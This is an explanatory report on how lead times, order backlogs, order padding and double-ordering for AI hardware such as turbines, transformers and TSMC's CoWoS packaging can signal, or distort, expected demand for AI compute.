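# Lead times and order backlogs for AI hardware as signals of expected compute demand

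## What lead times and backlogs measure

An AI data center houses servers that train and run AI models, and the equipment that powers and cools them. Suppliers make most of this hardware to order. The lead time is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. A supplier's backlog is the orders it has accepted but not yet delivered. Companies report backlogs in money or in physical units such as gigawatts (GW).

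Economists have long used such figures as early signs of production. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Manufacturers' Unfilled Orders (M3UFO) Survey* describes new orders as an indicator of future production commitments, and the ratio of unfilled orders to shipments as an indicator of pressure on factory capacity. Some AI hardware takes years to arrive, so orders for it also provide a dated record of how much computing capacity buyers forecast they would need.

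### One data center, followed backwards

Suppose the owner of a data center that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, wants to open it in January 2030.

The servers arrive last. Assembling them takes weeks once the parts are available, but some parts have long lead times. Optical components, which carry data between racks of servers, once took 12 to 16 weeks to arrive and now take 36 to 56, according to Supply Chain Connect's *The 2026 Supply Chain Supercycle*. The server builder therefore has to order them around the end of 2028. Cooling and other mechanical equipment took a little less time, about 26 to 40 weeks in the US and Canada in early 2026, according to the consultancy Linesight's *Supply chain*.

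Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* lists three critical inputs for the AI chips inside servers: logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory, called a fab, makes many processors at once. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips, the standard working memory of computers, placed beside the processor. Packaging connects the memory to the processor. Most leading AI chips use CoWoS, a packaging process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which also makes most of the processors.

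The chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, 6,000 of an older kind and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. A fab needs only months to turn a blank wafer into chips, but buyers reserve the capacity much earlier. Patel said that when Google asked TSMC for more wafers late in 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026 and suggested 2027 for the rest. He also said Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. New packaging lines are simpler to add than new fabs, which take two to three years to build. The chip designer therefore books wafers and packaging in 2028 at the latest for a 2030 opening, and may sign for memory in 2027.

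Patel estimates that constructing the building takes under a year, citing an Amazon site finished in eight months, while Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) gives roughly two years. Either way, the owner can start building after ordering the large power transformers, which reduce the voltage from long-distance lines to a level the site can use. Global Data Center Hub cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in which the average wait was 128 weeks for these transformers and 144 weeks for the largest units, which connect power plants to the grid. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) gives a wait of up to four years, roughly double that in 2021. On these figures, the owner would order the transformers between early 2026 and the middle of 2027.

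Power generation equipment has to be ordered earliest. If the local grid cannot supply a gigawatt, the owner or a power company may buy gas turbines. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports lead times of three years or more. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company, a power equipment maker that split from General Electric in 2024, was taking reservations in July 2026 for delivery in 2031. Waiting for the grid can take longer. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) gives ten years for new projects in Amsterdam and Tokyo, although that figure runs from planning to connection, so it covers much more than equipment delivery.

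These waits overlap, so the total wait is not their sum. Each item arrives at its order date plus its lead time, and the data center can open only when the last item is in place. An item's price has little to do with whether it arrives last. Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* notes that electrical equipment may account for less than 10% of a data center's cost, yet a delay in any link of the power chain can halt the whole project.

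A data center's start date depends on the slowest item that the owner cannot replace. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a plan for a site to start running within about 24 months, off the grid and on smaller gas turbines, with the main transformers coming later. Such workarounds make it risky to infer a delay from an equipment shortage. In the spring of 2026, news outlets repeated a claim that half of the US data center capacity due that year would be late or cancelled, partly because of a shortage of electrical parts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites, rejected the claim.

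Buyers order some parts further ahead than others, so orders placed in the same month are for computing capacity in different years. Patel says that a large portion of Google's planned $180 billion of investment in 2026 will go to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, and another portion to data centers due in 2027. A turbine order placed today is for computing capacity around the end of the decade, while an order for optical parts is for capacity next year.

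### What counts as an order

A firm order is one that the buyer cannot cancel without a heavy loss. A slot reservation is a weaker commitment, in which the customer pays for a place in the manufacturer's production schedule and makes the full order later. In the last quarter of 2025, GE Vernova signed contracts for 24 GW of gas turbine equipment, of which 21 GW were slot reservations and only 3 GW were firm orders, according to GreentechLead's *GE Vernova 2025 Results Show Strong Order Growth*. Customers also converted 8 GW of earlier reservations into orders, which brought new orders to 11 GW. The company shipped 3 GW, so its backlog grew by about 8 GW, from 33 GW.

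The book-to-bill ratio is a period's new orders divided by the deliveries billed in that period. The backlog grows when the ratio is above 1. If the 3 GW shipped that quarter counts as billed, the ratio was 11 to 3, or about 3.7. Counting every new contract as an order would raise it to 24 to 3, or 8.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturers' Shipments, Inventories, & Orders* counts only orders backed by binding legal documents, which it says include letters of intent, and subtracts cancellations. These statistics are of limited help for AI hardware. The ratio of unfilled orders to monthly shipments for US durable goods was 6.75 in October 2026, or nearly seven months of work, but the series leaves out semiconductor manufacturing, according to the notes to FRED's *Manufacturers' Unfilled Orders to Shipments Ratios* (2026). Anyone tracking AI hardware orders therefore has to rely mostly on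 company disclosures, and each company uses its own definitions.

When customers together order more than a supplier can make, the supplier divides its output among them, a practice called allocation, and customers receive less than they ordered. The Institute for Supply Management's *The Monthly Metric* (2019) describes an earlier case in which transistors, capacitors and resistors were "on allocation" and new orders waited behind a six-month backlog.

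### Backlog divided by output

Lead time and backlog are two views of the same queue. If a supplier serves customers in the order in which they came, a new customer waits until the supplier has worked through everything ahead:

lead time = backlog ÷ annual output

A supplier with a backlog of 80 GW and an output of 20 GW a year has a wait of four years. If it raises output to 24 GW a year, the wait falls to 3.3 years, even though customers' demand has not changed.

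The numbers are close to a real case. In GE Vernova's *2025 Investor Update* (2025), chief executive Scott Strazik said he expected to end that year with about 80 GW of gas turbines under contract and to reach an annual rate of 20 GW by the third quarter of 2026. He expected to get another 4 GW a year from existing factories in France and South Carolina. He also said that about 10 GW of supply was still open for 2029. A customer signing then could expect a turbine three to four years later, which is close to the wait calculated by dividing the backlog by the annual rate.

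However, small choices change this estimate considerably. Only about half of the 80 GW was backlog as the company defines it; the rest was slot reservations. Firm orders alone would fill two years at 20 GW a year. The company was also not yet making 20 GW a year. It shipped 3 GW in the last quarter of 2025, and at that pace the 80 GW would have taken more than six years. Anyone who quotes a lead time computed this way has to state which contracts it counts and whether it divides them by current or planned output.

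The division is a relative of Little's law, a theorem about queues. In the version of Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, the average number of items in a system, L, equals the average arrival rate, λ, times the average time that an item spends there, W:

L = λW

Over a long period T, the total time items spend waiting equals the average number present times T. It also equals the number of arrivals times the average wait. Setting the two equal and dividing by T gives Little's law, that the average number present equals the arrival rate times the average wait. Little and Graves apply it to an imagined chip fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in progress on average, so wafers spend an average of 45 days in the fab.

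Little's law assumes a queue of roughly constant size, in which everything that enters eventually leaves and the average age of the items is stable. AI order books don't reliably meet any of these conditions. They have been growing fast, so past averages understate how long a new customer will wait. The wait is therefore estimated by dividing today's backlog by future output.

Orders that never turn into deliveries are harder to account for. Little and Graves describe a shop that stocks 100 dolls and sells two a week, which suggests that a doll stays 50 weeks. But customers dislike the dolls with mauve hats, so those pile up on the shelves while the others sell sooner than the estimate suggests. A backlog may likewise include orders that will never be delivered. If customers abandoned a fifth of the 80 GW, the real wait would be 3.2 years instead of four.

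### Three causes of a longer wait

Suppose that a turbine maker starts with a backlog of 40 GW and an output of 20 GW a year, so that customers wait two years. The wait can grow to three years in any of these ways:

| What changes | Backlog | Annual output | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers want 20 GW more turbines | 60 GW | 20 GW | 3 years |
| Output falls by a third | 40 GW | 13.3 GW | 3 years |
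| Customers want the same turbines but order a year earlier | 60 GW | 20 GW | 3 years |

The quoted lead time is the same in every row. Output figures reveal the production problem in the middle row, but even the whole order book can't distinguish extra demand from earlier ordering. In both cases customers place 40 GW of orders in a year instead of 20, and the book-to-bill ratio jumps to 2. The difference becomes visible only later, when the extra turbines either go into service or turn out to be the next year's purchases made early.

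Earlier ordering also encourages more early ordering. Once the wait is three years, a customer who used to order two years ahead has to order three years ahead, which lengthens the queue and gives customers more reason to order early. In the AI build-out, for example, Global Data Center Hub reports that the oil company Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova roughly two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

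Economists who follow factory surveys know that slower deliveries can reflect disrupted supply rather than strong demand. Purchasing managers' indexes count slower deliveries as a sign of strength because suppliers are usually slow when they are busy. But in early 2020, as IHS Markit pointed out, deliveries slowed because the pandemic had shut factories in China. In May 2026, longer delivery times pushed one manufacturing index up to 57.3, its highest in almost three years, even though output and new orders had weakened. investingLive (2026) attributed the delays largely to the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

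### Orders as evidence of what buyers expect

The reason to take these series seriously despite all this is that buyers put money at risk when they order. A company that pays a deposit on a turbine for 2030, or signs for chips it cannot return, loses far more if the demand doesn't appear than someone who only forecasts it in a speech.

A buyer of AI computing has reason to order what it expects to need, because it can lose money by ordering too much or too little. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview that Anthropic has to reserve data centers a year or two ahead. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and on that trend it could have justified buying $1 trillion a year of computing from the end of 2027. If revenue then came to $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Ordering too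 little can also be expensive. Dylan Patel reports that AI labs have paid up to $2.40 an hour for older Nvidia chips that cost about $1.40 an hour to deploy.

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, mainly because AI does the research. People who expected one would want their hardware in place before it began, because computing capacity would be most valuable during the takeoff and no supplier could produce more at short notice. Dwarkesh Patel put it to Amodei that someone who really believes AI will soon match a country of geniuses should want the largest data center available. If the people closest to the technology held that belief, there should be some sign of it in orders for equipment that arrives in 2029 or 2030.

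Order backlogs may overstate expected compute demand. Customers who expect a supplier to cut their allocation can order more than they need, at little cost if cancelling is cheap. A slot reservation with a modest deposit is much weaker evidence of demand than a contract the customer can't cancel, but published totals often combine the two.

The orders may also be genuine but reflect only ordinary growth. In early 2026, Dylan Patel estimated that if Anthropic kept adding $6 billion of revenue a month for ten months, it would need about $40 billion of computing, or four more gigawatts, to serve the new business, with nothing extra for research. A buyer can therefore arrive at an order of that size by projecting recent sales growth forward. Nvidia committed to TSMC's capacity earlier than Google or Amazon did, though Patel does not think Nvidia's chief executive expects AI to automate software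 work completely. Turbine orders reflect demand from outside AI as well. Strazik named AI, new factories in the United States, and the electrification of buildings and transport as sources of GE Vernova's growth.

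## Why buyers order more than they need in a shortage

Orders often swing more widely than the demand behind them, and the swings tend to grow with each step up the supply chain. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) is the standard analysis of this pattern, known as the bullwhip effect. Procter & Gamble, for instance, found that distributors' orders for diapers varied more than consumer demand could explain. Makers of AI hardware are often several steps from the final customer. A memory maker may sell to a chip designer, which sells to a server builder, which sells to a cloud company, which rents capacity to the businesses that use it.

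Lee and colleagues showed that rational buyers would also cause the effect, which some earlier researchers had blamed on managers' mistakes. They gave four reasons. Buyers place orders in batches, perhaps once a month, so the supplier gets a rush of orders and then none. They stock up when prices are low. When their sales rise, they expect higher sales in the future and order extra. And when they expect a shortage, they order more than they need in order to get a larger share of the supply.

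Ordering ahead of growth distorts orders more when lead times are long, because the buyer has to cover higher expected sales for the whole wait. In the model of Lee and colleagues, demand in one period has a correlation of ρ with demand in the period before, and goods arrive v periods after the order. The variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is then

1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(v+1))(1 − ρ^(v+2)) ÷ (1 − ρ)

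If the correlation between sales in one period and the next (ρ) is 0.8, orders have 1.6 times the variance of sales when goods arrive immediately and 8.2 times when they take 12 periods to arrive. Orders for equipment with a long lead time can therefore be a poor guide to demand even when every buyer is honest. In a shortage, buyers also have a reason to deliberately overstate their needs.

### Two buyers and 100 units

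Suppose a supplier can make 100 units this year and has two customers, A and B, who each need 60. The supplier shares its output in proportion to orders. If both customers order what they need, orders total 120 and the fill rate, the share of an order that the buyer receives, is 100 ÷ 120, or 83%. Each customer gets 50 units and is 10 short.

Now suppose that A asks for 90 while B still asks for 60. Orders total 150, so A receives 90/150 of the 100 units produced, which is the 60 it needs, and B receives only 40. A padded its order, asking for more than it needed because it expected a cut. The padding moved 10 units from B to A without increasing total output.

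B can do the same calculation. To get 60 units when A orders 90, B has to order 135. A would then have to order about 203 to get its 60, and B about 304. Each buyer wants to order one and a half times as much as the other. If they end up padding their orders equally, each gets 50 units, just as when both told the truth, but the supplier's order book is now several times larger. If only one of them went back to ordering 60, it would get even less than 50.

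Lariviere and Cachon (1999) found in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* that this game may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of orders that both buyers would leave unchanged. In that case, a buyer can justify any order above its need, "no matter how large".

### Why padding has no natural limit

Buyers rarely know what their rivals have ordered, but they do know what share of their own last order arrived. A simple rule is to divide the need by the expected fill rate. A buyer that needs 60 units and expects to receive 83% of its order asks for 72. When both buyers follow this rule, the fill rate falls, and they have to revise their orders again:

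| Round | Each buyer's order | Total orders | Fill rate | Each buyer receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 120 | 83% | 50 |
| 2 | 72 | 144 | 69% | 50 |
| 3 | 86 | 173 | 58% | 50 |
| 4 | 104 | 207 | 48% | 50 |

Each round multiplies total orders by need ÷ supply. Here need is 20% above supply, so orders grow by 20% a round for as long as buyers keep revising them. Orders would hold steady only if need equaled supply.

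By round four, the supplier could truthfully announce that requests were twice its output, but underlying demand (what buyers would order if supply were plentiful and orders could not be cancelled) is still only 1.2 times output. If need were 5% above supply, the same rule would also double requests, though it would take 15 rounds. Truthful buyers who needed 200 units would produce the same ratio in round one. The ratio of requests to supply is therefore a poor measure of need unless one also knows how many times buyers have revised their orders, and how.

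Orders can total twice the supply even when there is no shortage. Suppose buyers A and B now need only 50 units each, but both are used to a fill rate of 50%. Each orders 100 and receives the 50 it needs. Both predicted the fill rate correctly, so neither has a reason to order less.

### What makes buyers stop

In practice, buyers limit how much extra they order, mostly because a surplus costs them money. In a model by Lee and colleagues that includes this cost, buyers have to order before anyone knows how much the supplier will make. If output falls short, the supplier divides it in proportion to orders. Otherwise, every buyer gets its whole order and pays to hold what it can't sell. Under these conditions, buyers still order more than they would with unlimited supply, but only up to a point.

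A simplified version with buyers A and B shows where that point is. Suppose output is equally likely to be 100 units or enough to fill every order, and that a surplus unit costs a buyer 1 while a missing unit costs 4. Each buyer then orders 100 units, although it needs 60. At that level, ordering one more unit brings an extra quarter of a unit in a shortage, which saves 1. If supply is ample, it brings one surplus unit, which costs 1. Because the two outcomes are equally likely, neither buyer gains by ordering more or less.

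Whenever the result is above 60, each buyer's order in this example is

order = (100 ÷ 4) × (odds of a shortage) × (cost of a missing unit ÷ cost of a surplus unit)

The odds of a shortage are its probability divided by the probability of ample supply. If the probability of a shortage rises from 50% to 80%, the odds rise from 1 to 4 and each buyer orders 400 units, although neither needs more than before. If the probability is 50% and a deposit doubles the cost of a surplus unit, the formula gives 50 units, which is less than the 60 each buyer needs, so both order 60.

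Over-ordering should be worst when buyers are nearly sure of a shortage, can cancel at little cost, and would lose a lot of money if a part were missing. Power transformers fit the last condition well because a missing one can hold up a whole data center.

Lenders also limit how much a company can pad orders that it has to finance, and suppliers may stop believing a company that often cancels. Ren (2003), in *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, found that long-term relationships can keep companies honest in their forecasts, because each side can punish the other for lying. This is more likely when the industry is stable and exaggeration is easy to detect. It is harder in AI hardware, where demand has been changing fast and some buyers are new companies with no track record.

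Padding can also build up along a supply chain. If a server builder orders 20% more chips than it needs, and the chip designer adds another 20% when it orders memory, the memory maker receives orders 44% above need. Lee and colleagues described the same buildup, in which wholesalers pad their orders when the manufacturer seems short of goods, and retailers pad theirs because they fear the wholesalers will run short.

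### Rules for sharing out scarce goods

The supplier's way of dividing its output determines whether padding pays. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, showed that a broad class of rules encourages buyers to exaggerate, while another class leads them to order exactly what they need. Take three rules and the same two buyers, who each need 60 units of an output of 100:

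| Rule | Both order 60 | A orders 90, B orders 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional: cut every order by the same percentage | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
| Linear: cut every order by the same number of units | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 65, B gets 35 |
| Uniform: offer everyone an equal share, and pass on what a buyer doesn't want | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

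Under the uniform rule, A gains nothing by asking for 90 or by asking for less than it needs, so it may as well order what it needs. Lariviere and Cachon proved that this rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which every buyer orders the amount it wants.

But suppliers have reasons not to use the uniform rule. If A needed 90 units and B needed 50, an equal split of 100 units would meet all of B's need and only 56% of A's. A proportional split would give them 64 and 36. Cachon and Lariviere found that no truthful rule maximizes the buyers' combined profit, and that switching to one can leave the supplier and even the buyers worse off.

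They also found that a supplier may build more capacity under an allocation rule that gives buyers a reason to inflate their orders than under one that leads them to order what they need. Even then, its capacity will look far too small next to the inflated orders, so a long queue of unmet orders is weak evidence that the supplier has been too cautious about expanding.

### Double-ordering

A buyer can also order the same items from two or more suppliers and cancel the surplus later. This practice, called double-ordering, is harder to detect than padding because each order may be for a reasonable amount. If a power company needs 10 turbines and orders 10 from each of two makers, neither order exceeds the company's need, but an analyst who adds up the makers' backlogs counts 20 turbines.

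Armony and Plambeck (2005), in *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment*, modeled how double-ordering misleads a manufacturer that sells through two distributors. They took up the question after the network equipment maker Cisco wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory. In their model, a customer who finds both distributors out of stock sometimes orders from both, then cancels one order when the other arrives. Customers may also give up waiting and cancel everything. The manufacturer sees all the orders and cancellations but doesn't know that some orders are duplicates.

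It then overestimates demand by

overestimate = (share of customers who order twice when both distributors are out of stock) × (share of time both are out of stock)

If half of these customers order twice and both distributors are out of stock 80% of the time, the estimate of demand is 40% too high. If everyone orders twice and both distributors are always out of stock, the estimate is twice the true demand. Armony and Plambeck proved for some versions of the model that the error shrinks as the manufacturer adds capacity, because customers then find both distributors out of stock less often.

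The manufacturer also mistakes the cancellation of duplicate orders for impatience. A customer who orders from two distributors cancels one order when the other is delivered, but the manufacturer concludes that it has more customers than it does and that slow delivery is driving them away. If demand is stable, it ends up building too much capacity. In the short term it can instead build too little, for example when it starts with more capacity than it needs and adding more is expensive.

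According to MHL News' *Invisible duplicate orders impact sales forecasts*, Plambeck said that Cisco did not allow for duplicate orders in its backlog, so it kept expecting high demand after the technology economy had begun to slow. She added that Intel and other semiconductor companies had similar trouble. The remedy in the model is to match orders by customer, because two orders from the same customer at about the same time probably reflect one need. A manufacturer can do this if it can see who its distributors' customers are, but it is much harder when the duplicate order was placed with a competitor.

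### Evidence from real orders

The evidence closest to AI hardware comes from the companies that make machines for chip factories. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers 3,031 orders that one of the largest chip manufacturers placed with 78 equipment suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The manufacturer forecast its purchases two years or more ahead with "soft orders", which it could move or cancel freely. It usually placed a firm order only three to six months before delivery.

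The manufacturer turned 53.2% of its soft orders into firm ones and cancelled the rest, so its soft orders were 88% higher than its actual purchases.

Applying that percentage to today's order books would be a mistake. The study covers both a boom and a collapse in chip demand, so some of the cancelled orders were probably honest forecasts that turned out wrong. As the industry's most important customer, the manufacturer could insist on free cancellation, whereas buyers of gas turbines now pay deposits. Each machine had only one supplier, so none of the cancellations came from placing duplicate orders with rival equipment makers.

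The study also shows that suppliers delivered later when the manufacturer had often cancelled or rescheduled orders. The expected lead time grew by about a quarter of a month for every month the manufacturer moved an order's delivery date. Past cancellations caused longer delays in an upturn than in a downturn. The manufacturer, in turn, cancelled more of its orders with suppliers that had delivered late.

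In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues inferred from a supplier's behavior that it treated a cancellation as about twice as costly as a delay, and holding unsold stock as about three times as costly. It therefore started work late on orders it didn't trust. This means a quoted lead time can reflect the supplier's distrust as well as its workload. If buyers respond to the longer wait by padding their orders more, the supplier will trust their orders even less.

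Studies of other industries are more mixed. Bray and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, found that stores rushed to stock up when they expected their supplier to run short, which made the bullwhip effect stronger. But Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007) looked for the effect in US industry data and found it weaker than expected. Wholesalers generally showed it, while most retailers and manufacturers did not.

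Some upstream industries fluctuate much more than the industries they supply. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) found that US oil and gas drilling fluctuates about three times as much as production itself. Semiconductor production likewise fluctuates far more than industrial production as a whole. These comparisons don't show how much of the volatility comes from padded orders, since ordinary forecasting and changes in investment would also make upstream output more volatile. Padding is best treated as a risk that depends on the terms of each market, rather than a fixed percentage to subtract from every order book.

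### Over-ordering without a reason

The theory so far assumes that buyers pad their orders because they benefit from it. Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, tested whether buyers would pad their orders even when they had nothing to gain. They used the Beer Distribution Game, a classroom exercise in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery, and each orders from the next.

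In this version, players had nothing to gain from over-ordering. Each supplier had only one customer, so there were no rivals to compete with for supply. The brewery had no capacity limit, and every player knew that customer demand was constant. Even so, 22% of players placed orders more than 25 times as large as that demand.

Sterman's *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* describes how over-ordering escalates in the game. A few players order slightly more than they need, and their suppliers run out. The suppliers order more, but new goods take time to arrive. Players who have received only part of their orders worry and order still more. Eventually the brewery catches up, everyone has far too much stock, and orders collapse.

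The classroom experiment is poor evidence of how much AI companies pad their orders, because its players risk much less than a company that buys turbines, and a large company has finance staff who review its purchases. But it shows that a shortage can produce excess orders even when the rules give buyers no reason to place them, so an analyst can't rule out padding just by showing that it would be unprofitable.

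### Remedies

Lee and colleagues argued that free returns, generous cancellation terms and unlimited order sizes all encourage buyers to pad their orders, and recommended contracts that restrict them. In one common form of contract, the buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. It may change the forecast by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and then the order is binding. A buyer that first forecasts 100 units must therefore buy at least 59.5, so padding can leave it with goods it doesn't want.

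Deposits similarly make a surplus more expensive, as do take-or-pay clauses, which make the buyer pay for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't take delivery. A deposit reduces padding less when a shortage would cost the buyer more. In the earlier example, doubling the cost of a surplus unit ended the padding because a missing unit cost only four times as much. If a missing unit cost 40 times as much, each buyer would order 1,000 units before the deposit and 500 after it, still more than eight times its need. So paying a deposit does not prove that a customer needs everything it ordered. The deposit has to be compared with the loss that a missing part would cause.

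Suppliers can also share information about their production and stocks. Lee and colleagues thought this would discourage buyers from ordering extra because of an imagined shortage, though it can't determine who goes without in a real one. If buyers are panicking, some measures may backfire. Sterman gives the example of gasoline shortages, in which officials limit purchases or let drivers buy only on alternate days. Such rules should help if drivers are acting rationally, but they may convince frightened drivers that the shortage is serious and bring more of them to the pumps.

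Suppliers can address the problem more directly by getting data on what their customers sell or use, so that they don't have to infer demand from orders. When Lee and colleagues wrote their paper, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple were increasingly asking resellers for sales data. But buyers have traditionally kept such data to themselves, and Lee and colleagues left open why a buyer should share it.

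A supplier can also ignore current orders and divide scarce goods according to past purchases. General Motors allocated scarce cars to its dealers this way, and Lee and colleagues recommended the practice because a buyer can't increase its share by inflating today's order. However, a buyer can increase its future share by buying more now. *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) analyzes this problem using a model with two buyers and two periods, with no shortage in the first period and a possible one in the second.

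In their version of the rule, the buyer with higher past sales first receives units equal to its lead over the other buyer, and the two then split the rest equally. Suppose again that the supplier can make 100 units, and that A and B each need only 40 in a quiet year. If A buys 60 and B buys 40, A has a lead of 20. In a shortage the next year, A gets those 20 units plus half of the remaining 80, or 60 in total, while B gets 40. A has bought 20 units it didn't need in the quiet year to get 10 more in the shortage than an equal split would have given it.

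B has the same incentive, so both buy more than they need in the quiet year, up to 50 each if they think a shortage likely and costly enough. Neither then has a lead, so both get 50 in the shortage, the same as under an equal split. The supplier benefits because it sells capacity that would have stood idle. Cachon and Lariviere proved that, for a given price and capacity, the supplier never earns less under this rule than under an equal split, and the buyers never earn more. When capacity is very tight, the buyers can lose more than the supplier gains.

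Allocating chips by past purchases moves the distortion in measured demand from orders to deliveries. If buyers believe that this year's purchases will determine their share of next year's supply, they will take and pay for some chips just to secure that share. Deliveries can therefore overstate what buyers need, even though analysts often prefer them to orders because buyers have paid for them.

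## Reading the allocation of advanced packaging

TSMC cannot fill all its orders for CoWoS packaging, so it must divide its capacity among customers. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that packaging was so tight it was limiting his customers' growth. Analysts use estimates of each customer's share to forecast how many AI chips will exist a year later.

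### How CoWoS works

An AI processor exchanges several terabytes of data a second with its memory, and the wires on an ordinary circuit board are too coarse to carry that much. 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* describes CoWoS, the alternative that TSMC introduced in 2011.

TSMC starts with an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that is still part of a round wafer 300 mm across. It places the processor chips and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer and attaches them with tiny solder bumps, so that they can exchange data through the wiring. TSMC then cuts the wafer into separate modules and mounts each one on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the server. The process is called chip on wafer on substrate, after the order of these steps.

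CoWoS comes in three versions. CoWoS-S uses a solid piece of silicon as the interposer, and CoWoS-R uses layers of wiring without the silicon. CoWoS-L, now the main version for AI accelerators, puts small silicon bridges only where chips need the densest connections. This design costs less and warps less than one large piece of silicon, and it allows larger packages.

Packaging became a bottleneck partly because it had been a small part of TSMC's business. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang said in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging used to account for less than 10% of the company's capital spending. Then, within a few years, almost every leading AI chip came to need CoWoS, and each generation needed a larger package.

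### Larger packages, fewer per wafer

Engineers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, 26 by 33 mm. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 call, the company is mass-producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and 14-reticle versions.

The table shows roughly how many interposers fit on one wafer, assuming nearly square shapes and an unusable edge of 3 mm.

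| Interposer size | Dimensions | Number per wafer | Share of wafer used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 reticles | 52 × 66 mm | 14 | 68% |
| 5 reticles | 65 × 66 mm | 11 | 67% |
| 9 reticles | 78 × 99 mm | 5 | 55% |
| 14 reticles | 104 × 116 mm | 3 | 51% |

Going from four reticles to 14 makes the interposer 3.5 times as large but cuts the number that fit on a wafer by a factor of almost five, because large rectangles fit badly in a circle. Each package holds more chips, so computing power per wafer falls by only about a quarter if it is proportional to area. TSMC is also working on CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. TSMC (2026) told investors in April that it was building a pilot line and expected production a couple of years later.

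### From wafers to accelerators

The conversion from packaging capacity to chips is

accelerators per year = wafers per month × 12 × packages per wafer × yield

The yield is the share of packages that work. Take Nvidia's Rubin, which has two processor chips of nearly one reticle each and eight HBM stacks, and assume that it needs an interposer of four reticles. TSMC does not publish its packaging yields (Wei called the yield on five-reticle packages "very good"), so assume 95%. Each 1,000 wafers a month then gives

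1,000 × 12 × 14 × 0.95 ≈ 160,000 accelerators a year

With a yield of 85%, the result is 143,000. With a five-reticle interposer and the original yield, it is 125,000. An accelerator forecast based on wafer counts can therefore easily be off by a fifth, even if the counts are exact.

The type of chip matters more. Nvidia also uses CoWoS for its Vera server processors, and 华尔街见闻 reports expected shipments of 5.75 million, which need more than 100,000 wafers. That is up to 57 processors per wafer, about four times as many as for Rubin accelerators. Wei said in July that AI agents were reviving demand for such general-purpose processors in data centers. If these processors take a growing share of CoWoS output, the number of wafers will rise faster than the number of accelerators.

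### How much capacity there is

TSMC publishes almost no figures on its advanced packaging, so most estimates come from analysts and suppliers. In October 2025 TSMC declined to quantify its CoWoS plans for 2026, according to a summary by VectorShift. The outside estimates rose from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000 or 40,000 a year later and about 75,000 at the end of 2025.

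AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report, gives CoWoS figures of 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes the 2027 figure to "market chatter".

The figures are consistent if each is a monthly rate that TSMC reaches late in the year. A straight line from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028 passes through 195,000 at the end of 2027. The equipment schedule also supports this reading. Chen reported in July 2026 that toolmakers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders, and that tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive. Tools ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest and would still need installing, so TSMC is unlikely to run at 200,000 a month from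 January.

Multiplying a year-end monthly rate by 12 overstates the year's output when capacity is growing. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during 2027, it will package about 2 million wafers that year, but multiplying the year-end rate by 12 gives 2.4 million. Morgan Stanley forecasts demand of 2.68 million wafers for 2027, according to 华尔街见闻, which is about a third more than TSMC would supply with steady growth. The forecast covers global demand from key customers, so other packaging companies may meet some of it. The rest would have to wait unless TSMC expands faster or demand turns out to be smaller.

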